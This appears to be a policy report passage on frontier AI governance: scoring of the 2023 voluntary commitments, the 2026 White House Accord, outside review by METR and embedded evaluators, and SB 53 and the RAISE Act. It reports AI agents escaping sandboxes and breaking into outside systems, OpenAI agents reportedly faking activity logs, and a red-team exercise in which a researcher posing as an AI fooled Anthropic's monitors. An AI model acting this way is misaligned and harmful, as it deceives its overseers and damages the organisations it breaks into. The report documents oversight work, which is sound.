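The researchers used only what companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They searched by hand and with an AI search tool. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item, and agreed on 363. The whole team then settled the other 117. About seven items per company were therefore disputed, and each is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small gaps between companies mean little.

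The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 items (83 percent), followed by Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23. Apple came last with four, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

| Promise | Items | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
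| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Attacking models before release | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The score at the top of the table is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models got all four points automatically. The eight companies that made them averaged about 84 percent, still the best result for any promise. The automatic points also raised some overall scores. Without those four items, Inflection's would fall from 37 to 27 percent and Anthropic's from 80 to 77.

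The two figures at the bottom differ because the study is inconsistent. Wang and colleagues give 17 percent in their summary and 23 percent in their results, and the difference is entirely due to Palantir, which gets zero in one calculation and full marks in the other. The lower figure is probably right, since they also write that no company got full marks for this promise. With either figure, this promise had the lowest score of the eight.

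### Anthropic's score for protecting its weights

The first item on this promise, for example, required a secure environment for storing and working with the weights. Anthropic got the point because it had written that it was introducing two-person approval controls and other measures specifically to protect the weights. It got the second point because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider risk programme.

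The third item was limiting access to employees who need it for their work. Anthropic's policy described tools for managing access but did not specifically say that the company restricted access to the weights. The researchers therefore gave Anthropic two points out of three, or 67 percent.

OpenAI and Microsoft also scored 67 percent, but for a different pair of items than Anthropic. Both described a secure environment and limits on access but, unlike Anthropic, neither showed that it had an insider programme.

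The missing point is weak evidence of how well Anthropic guarded its weights in 2024, because it may have restricted access without writing it down. The rules on access that it published with ASL-3 in May 2025 would very likely have earned the third point. That month it also stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand insiders with access to the weights. It would still have kept the second point, which required only that a programme exist. A rescoring in June 2025 would therefore probably have given Anthropic full marks just after it narrowed its standard.

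### What a low score shows

A zero can mean that the company did nothing, that it acted but published nothing, or that the researchers missed the document. The researchers acknowledge that companies often bury or remove such pages. Only the promise about public reports committed the companies to publishing what they did, so a zero is stronger evidence of inaction on that promise than on the others.

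A zero for weight security is weak evidence of how well a company protects its weights, because companies have good reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves. The promise also made little sense for signatories that hardly develop models of their own, and such companies may account for some of the eleven zeros. Still, the need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse the low scores, because at least one company published enough to satisfy each item. A company can disclose that it has an insider-threat programme without explaining how it detects those threats.

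Eight companies scored zero on rewards for reporting weaknesses. Most of them probably had no such scheme for their AI systems, since a company that offers bounties has every reason to advertise them so that people will claim them. Salesforce said it had kept this promise because it ran a bounty programme, but it did not specify that the programme covered AI, so the researchers gave it no credit.

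If the researchers could not find a public report that a company had promised, the company broke its pledge, unless they overlooked the report. Even OpenAI missed two of the seven items, because the researchers found no adequate account of its main model's limitations or suitable uses.

High scores need similar care, since a company can publish a policy without following it. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. All sixteen companies got the point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with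 the government.

It is harder still to tell whether the promises changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for advanced AI, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Membership itself helped with at most two items, or about 7 percentage points, so it doesn't explain the gap. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69 percent, and those in the second averaged 45 percent. But all the first-round companies except Inflection belong to the forum, and Inflection scored below the second-round average. The high scorers seem more likely to have done well because they had large safety teams and a habit of publishing than because signing early made them careful. Wang and colleagues likewise suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the promises.

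An earlier check by MIT Technology Review had a similar limitation because it relied on the companies' own short answers. A year after the first signing, the magazine asked the seven original companies what they had done, and six replied. It found progress on testing and watermarking but less on sharing information.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a goal, define what would count as reaching it, and suit the kind of company that signs. They also want companies to report publicly, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. Anthropic already had a web page that matched its actions to its promises, which the researchers praised without endorsing its claims. Companies would still be reporting on themselves, but employees and outside researchers would have specific claims to dispute.

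### The Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia had also made the 2023 promises, but xAI had not. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023 and scored well in the study, were not among the six. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces an executive order of the same day that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

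The agreement fits on one page, with a second for signatures. It followed a series of incidents in which AI models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems, including the OpenAI model attack on Hugging Face in July. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up.

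| Layer | Who is responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's own controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways |
| 2 | An internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls are working |
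| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all of these and make sure that problems are fixed |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless.

For now, the Accord imposes no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". The vice president welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

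### What the outside auditor would examine

In 2023 the companies promised to let outside experts attack their models. Under the Accord, outsiders examine a company's controls instead, which could uncover problems that a test of the model would miss. Before the Hugging Face incident, for instance, OpenAI left some of its research runs unmonitored. A tester who received the finished model could not have discovered that, but an auditor who asked which runs the company monitored might have.

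The layers above the controls also address a real weakness, which is that staff who see a danger may lack the power to make anyone act. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI had this weakness, and a board committee that hears directly from the internal team and the auditor could have demanded an answer. Internal audit was also missing from most of the frameworks that SaferAI graded.

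An audit's value depends heavily on details that neither Mascellino nor Basu reports, such as who chooses and pays the auditor, how much access the auditor gets, and what happens if the company disagrees with the findings. An auditor also needs a standard, and until the companies agree on one, each auditor will probably have to judge a company by rules that the company wrote. Such an audit could confirm that the monitoring works as designed without showing whether the design is good enough for a model like Astra.

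### Whether outsiders can check it

Parts of the Accord are easier to check than most of the 2023 promises. Whether a company has an outside auditor or an independent board committee is a yes-or-no question. The company can name both without helping a thief or a competitor, so the excuse for silence about weight security wouldn't apply. Anyone repeating the 2025 study for the Accord would need much less interpretation to assess these items than to assess "empowering" a team or "protecting children".

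The promise to keep models from hacking is also fairly specific. Outsiders can tell that a company has failed if a victim or the company itself reports a break-in. Anthropic had by then disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission. But a lack of reports doesn't prove that a company has kept the promise, and a company that looks hard for break-ins and discloses them will appear worse than one that doesn't look.

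Outsiders may not learn whether the controls work, which is what matters most. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and neither account of the Accord mentions a duty to publish them. In 2023 the companies had at least promised public reports on their models. The Accord also appears to set no deadline for the auditors to start work. If the six companies followed the 2025 study's recommendation, they would publish their first progress reports at the end of March 2027.

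In early November, after the Accord was signed, the accounting firm EY published advice for directors. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) discusses how boards can oversee AI more actively. EY has an interest in the subject, since audits are a large part of its business. The embedded assessments that OpenAI announced on 16 November are close to the work described in the third layer. Anthropic had already committed to embedded evaluators in Amodei's September essay, so the Accord is not the only reason for outside scrutiny at the companies that signed it.

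## How developers consult other bodies that set standards

The outside auditors promised in the September Accord will need a standard to audit against. A developer that doesn't want to write one alone can adopt a standard that another organisation has published, write one with its competitors, or let outsiders examine its risk assessment. Adopting a published standard mostly changes how a company organises its work. Writing one with competitors can produce common tests and terms, but competition law limits what rivals may agree to do with the results. Outside examiners can correct specific claims about a specific model if they see enough and may publish what they find.

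### General standards from NIST and ISO

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a similar one for managing AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which groups its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes the company's approach to risk as "informed by" ISO 42001 and the NIST framework. OpenAI goes further on security, where it has ISO 27001 certification and pays for audits that check whether its controls worked over a period of time. Anthropic planned in October 2024 to have a council of executives oversee its security, following an approach aligned with ISO 27001. Certification is a stronger claim than being "informed by" a standard, because an auditor can refuse to certify a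 company but nobody can disprove that a standard informed its approach.

These standards set out how a company should manage risk, but the company decides how much risk to accept. Under ISO 27001, for example, a company lists what it needs to protect, assesses the threats, chooses controls, checks that they work and corrects the failures. Suppose one developer treats a model as too dangerous if it gives a novice a 1 percent chance of making a weapon, and another sets the limit at 20 percent. Both could record their limits, put a manager in charge, run the tests on time and pass the same management audit. This flexibility makes sense in a standard that covers both a hospital's booking software and a frontier model, but it means a certificate can't show whether a model is safe to release.

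OpenAI wrote its own risk tiers rather than taking them from ISO or NIST. The top tier for cyberattacks uses almost the same words as the Critical threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Security has a similar gap, since ISO 27001 does not grade a company by the attackers it can stop. Developers took the idea of grading security this way from RAND's security levels. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes how this happened, based on Painter's experience advising companies on their frameworks as METR's policy director. The companies' security teams were already experts and rarely asked why a framework should require particular measures. They mostly wanted to know what other companies had committed to, though they also asked whether the higher levels were commercially viable. One person told Painter that a start-up of 30 people might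 have to stop its research and move everyone to security.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members know what frontier models can do, so they are better placed than a general standards body to say when a model becomes dangerous. In 2025 the forum published technical reports on the parts of a safety framework, including one on types of risk and thresholds. The reports compare methods and describe good practice, but they do not set a level of danger at which every member must act.

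The forum's members still differ on whether to have a threshold for cyberattacks or manipulation, and on how large a speed-up in AI research counts as dangerous. OpenAI says it considers the forum's feedback where appropriate when it identifies risks, but gives no example of a threshold it changed as a result.

The forum has achieved more by pooling evidence. For instance, it helped pay for the laboratory trial with novices. A company can use such results without accepting anybody else's threshold, which probably makes this kind of cooperation easier.

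### What competition law allows

American antitrust law also gives rival developers a reason to go no further than shared methods. It forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements to limit output. A company may hold back its own model, but an agreement among several companies to hold back theirs leaves customers with less choice. Good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

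On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported that month. This may be hard to prove, since executives can make similar statements without agreeing to. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep release dates and the pace of training out of safety talks. Those subjects matter most if Anthropic is right that a pause by one company alone would be ineffective.

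Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust*, published in November 2026. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could reassure companies that they may share jailbreaks and testing methods, which few would regard as restricting competition. It would help less with a joint delay, because it does not bind the courts or stop private lawsuits. The White House's part in the September Accord does not exempt the signatories from antitrust law either.

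### METR's objections to a staff survey

Outside review doesn't require rival companies to agree on anything. Painter argued in early 2025 that the field needed much more outside review. He worried that companies would publish long evaluations that no qualified outsider read, and that readers would mistake an exploration of a model's capabilities for proof of its limits.

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments in 2025. In October, METR (2025) examined a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage, and agreed that the risk was very low. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report for Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR five passages that were missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

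METR disagreed more sharply in its third review, published on 8 May 2026, which covered the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated AI research. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

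METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises that survey in detail. The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 percent, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

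Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but did not follow up in the same way with people whose answers implied less risk. METR had no reason to think that anyone had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Staff also read at the start of the survey that it would help rule a higher safety level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might encourage low answers. It had also come to doubt, after its earlier trials with software developers, that people accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

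Anthropic stated in its report that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence, it told METR that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR considered this a significant error in how the report presented the evidence.

METR also objected to the reasoning, because a model that can't replace every researcher might still run all the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction. That could speed up AI progress enormously. This was a good objection, since Anthropic declared its threshold met in November but didn't say it could already replace its researchers.

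METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, largely because of its own tests and months of public use without a credible report of the model automating an important field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the Risk Report. This matters for later models, because a survey that can't detect a 40 percent risk would be just as reassuring about a more dangerous model.

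### What Anthropic changed

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. By 27 April it had written two versions of the review, one about the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would correct the survey result. The correction would say that fifteen participants put the chance below half after the follow-up and that one did not directly answer. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the first version, which keeps the criticism of the uncorrected text.

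METR also asked for a larger sample, neutral wording, an answer option for chances below 1 percent, and measures that would give earlier warning, such as trends in the efficiency of training methods. Anthropic's August Risk Report discussed leading indicators of acceleration, which is the kind of evidence METR had requested, though the company may have planned to do this anyway.

The clearest benefit of outside review came from collecting material for METR, before METR had read it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in July the company searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. In August, staff collecting the material for METR came across records the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to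 about 481 million records. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found no further case of similar severity. Claude was checking the conduct of other Claude models, which is a reason for outsiders to check as well.

### The pilot with four companies

A review of one company can't show whether its rivals have the same weaknesses. METR (2025) therefore planned to review several companies regularly and combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was the first attempt, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The report covered the month from 16 February and assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could deliberately cause harm, for instance by running copies of themselves outside the company's control.

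The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and see private evidence about how the companies controlled their agents. METR also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI at work. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary, adds that each company received a private report. The companies could decide which of their private information METR published but could not edit its text. METR stated that, apart from the cases it noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Each company probably still learned more about its own weaknesses than the public did.

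In a related test, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, acting as an AI model trying to escape notice. According to METR (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that evading the monitors would be very hard for current models, whose reasoning the company can read. This may no longer hold if later models, like Astra, gain more control over what their reasoning reveals.

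METR lists a similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October 2026. One METR employee and one from the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring and found new weaknesses.

### Testing by the US and UK governments

Government institutes can also examine models and, unlike private reviewers, may have access to classified knowledge about weapons. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests developers' models by voluntary arrangement. Under these arrangements, the institutes can find problems and recommend remedies but cannot block a release.

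Such tests can lead to quick repairs. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the American institute had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the British institute tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it usually did at the time, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. The institute published an account on 4 August and no longer gives models internet access by default.

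The institute published findings that embarrassed both Anthropic and itself, which reflects well on its independence. The episode also shows that outside testers need safety rules of their own, particularly when they test a model without its safeguards.

### Anthropic's rules for external review

Anthropic treats external review as an experiment because there are no established organisations or procedures for it. Its policy requires a full review only when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the AI research threshold. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions are heavy enough.

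The trust can also request a review in other cases, and since April 2026 it has had to approve the reviewers. Otherwise, the executives whose judgement is under review would choose their own reviewers. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review of the August report, and thought it should request one next time. METR reviewed two sections of that report anyway.

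Reviewers must know how tests of AI can mislead, and must have reasons to be candid. Their organisation may not have a financial stake in Anthropic. The people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial stake in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. The policy also warns against teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. At least one reviewer must see each section, with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. The reviewers then comment on the evidence, the reasoning and the public redactions. They may write what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct, but may not publish confidential information.

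Reviews can appear too late to influence the executives' decision. Reviewers receive an approved report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish within 30 days, so a review can come out more than a month after the decision. METR took longer over the August report, publishing its reviews on 20 October and 5 November. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

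About once a year, Anthropic must also hire a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is looser, since it says only that the company "may" seek advice from outside experts.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, developers began to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Apollo Research, a former nonprofit, now a company, that tests whether models deceive their developers, set out the reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. By then the developer may have used it internally for a long time, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test. Testing the finished model also would not reveal gaps in the developer's monitoring.

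Anthropic acted first. On 18 September, its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. On 15 October, the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

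METR's team of six has company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require the team to redact some sensitive findings. The article also cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

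OpenAI's 16 November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce are narrower. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's 12 September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Each group instead gets the access OpenAI considers necessary for its task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run.

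Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out this behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

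Under a more restrictive condition, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against errors and gossip, but employees may be the only source of evidence for a problem that left no written record.

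Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may not achieve much if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. None of the published terms described here requires a company to stop work if an evaluator objects.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

METR does not depend on developers' fees. It evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026) and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It does accept free access to models and computing credits from developers. It depends mainly on their goodwill, because a developer that dislikes its reviews can decline the next one. METR has also advised many companies on their frameworks, so it sometimes judges a company by rules it helped shape.

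Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when customers trust the technology. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned it down. These evaluators' work may still be good, but readers have more reason to want a second opinion. Anthropic acknowledged in September that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should see or how they should report.

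The developers choose who examines them, except that the trust votes on Anthropic's external reviewers. They have also kept some control over publication, though Anthropic's control has changed considerably within a year.

| METR's work in 2026 | What Anthropic provided | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the AI research section of the February report (May) | A private supplement, the survey questions and answers to METR's questions | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
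| Summary on Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Could review and edit, with METR approving the final text |
| Review of the misalignment section of the August report (October) | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic (November) | About 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff | Could redact private information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

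In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the October review as relatively lightweight and say they had agreed to it before Anthropic announced the new access. They made small changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions.

Anthropic redacted much more in November, after giving METR far more material to review. An evaluator who reads only a finished report sees little confidential information, so the lack of redactions in the earlier reviews is weak evidence of how open the company was. The concern about secrecy is also justified, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

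METR accepted redactions in November in return for being allowed to disclose that they existed, say whether its findings depended on them, and freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust, but METR doesn't sell the model and had already told them when a reassuring conclusion rested on a poor survey.

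## What the law now requires and what developers promise beyond it

Outside evaluators work at Anthropic and OpenAI at the companies' invitation, and no regulator could fine either company for sending them away. Safety frameworks, however, are no longer purely voluntary. Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to penalise a large AI developer for breaking its own framework. New York will be able to do the same from 1 January 2027, and the European Union has related rules.

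Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules, which is roughly what Karnofsky had hoped for when he said companies would try out practices that lawmakers could adopt. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, acknowledges that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but adds that some of them reported too little to protect the public.

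### Three sets of rules

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same figure | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million | Any company offering such a model in the EU |
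| Main documents | Public framework; public report with each new frontier model | Public framework and disclosures; registration with the state | Framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where needed |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
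| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties on 2 August 2025, fines a year later |

In California, a large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the protection of unreleased weights, and risks from the company's own use of its models. In its report on each new model, the company must summarise its risk assessments, give their results and state how far outsiders took part. A system card can serve as this report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

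The law covers catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if a model contributes to it by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

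New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it close to California's law. The law firm Davis Polk explains that large developers must publish frameworks and follow them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* adds that private citizens can't sue under the act.

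New York has given its regulators more power and resources. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that the department's new AI office made that hire in September, when the governor said the state might also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". Registration opened on 10 November, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the deadline as 1 January. A week after registration opened, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*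 (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law, and the Illinois law takes effect in 2027.

The European code is voluntary. The AI Act imposes the duties, and a company can sign the code, published in July 2025, to show that it meets them. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the act still applies to it.

### The attack that OpenAI did not have to report

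The first large test of California's reporting rule came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A state official said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports, but OpenAI disclosed it anyway.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require a death, an injury or actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to bring it out doesn't count.

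KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes this exception to cover the test OpenAI was running. The wording seems narrower, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The attack was therefore arguably reportable, although the state would also have had to find a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

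The narrow definition was partly a late compromise. The final amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to the California Legislature's analysis. OpenAI had opposed the law but has since asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### From a published promise to a fine

Suppose a company promises to test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons, then skips the test. Before 2026, employees and journalists could complain, but no California law specifically made the promise binding. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its safety framework. If the company skips the test now, only the attorney general can sue it under that law, for up to $1 million per violation.

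The company can still change the promise without the state's approval, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic's voluntary rule sets an earlier deadline, requiring the company to publish changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy by the day they take effect.

Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million late in the process, which is only 0.2 percent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. A company probably has more to fear from the publicity and from an investigation, in which the state can demand internal documents.

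Under voluntary frameworks, the evidence of bad faith is usually inside the company. SB 53 also helps with this problem by protecting employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on what the company has done about a complaint. Contractors lost this protection in the late amendments.

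*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while the government verifies their claims. So far the approach relies more on trust than on verification. A July 2025 draft would have required yearly outside audits of whether companies followed their own protocols, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law doesn't. Singer and colleagues think California needs to strengthen its means of evaluation and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. At the August hearing, the committee's chair said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

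### Whether vague wording pays

A law that penalises broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. One developer might promise to release a model only if it refuses 95 percent of forbidden requests in a stated test, while another promises "appropriate" safeguards. If both release models that refuse 91 percent, the first developer has broken its framework and could be fined. The second probably hasn't, though its model did equally well.

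The law requires a framework to address all ten subjects, and the attorney general can penalise a company whose document falls short. But the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's September 2025 analysis says that developers only have to disclose whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A company may therefore satisfy the law even if its answers on all ten subjects are vague.

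xAI's numerical limits are the most suggestive case. The framework that contained them was dated 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and the version without them took effect six months later. Its replacement condition, that xAI must find the systemic risks acceptable, closely follows the wording of the European code. This looks like a company swapping a limit it could visibly break for a legal formula. But xAI may also have dropped the old limits because they measured catastrophic risk poorly. SB 53 requires a published justification for a material change, and although the June document contains none, xAI may have published one elsewhere.

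A regulator could reduce the incentive by setting a minimum level of detail. Singer and colleagues list how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California faces in implementing the law. New York's financial regulator may be better placed to act, because SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable general power to write rules.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first it had treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had judged the Seoul signatories a year earlier, alleged that the release broke SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute as a possible first test of the law.

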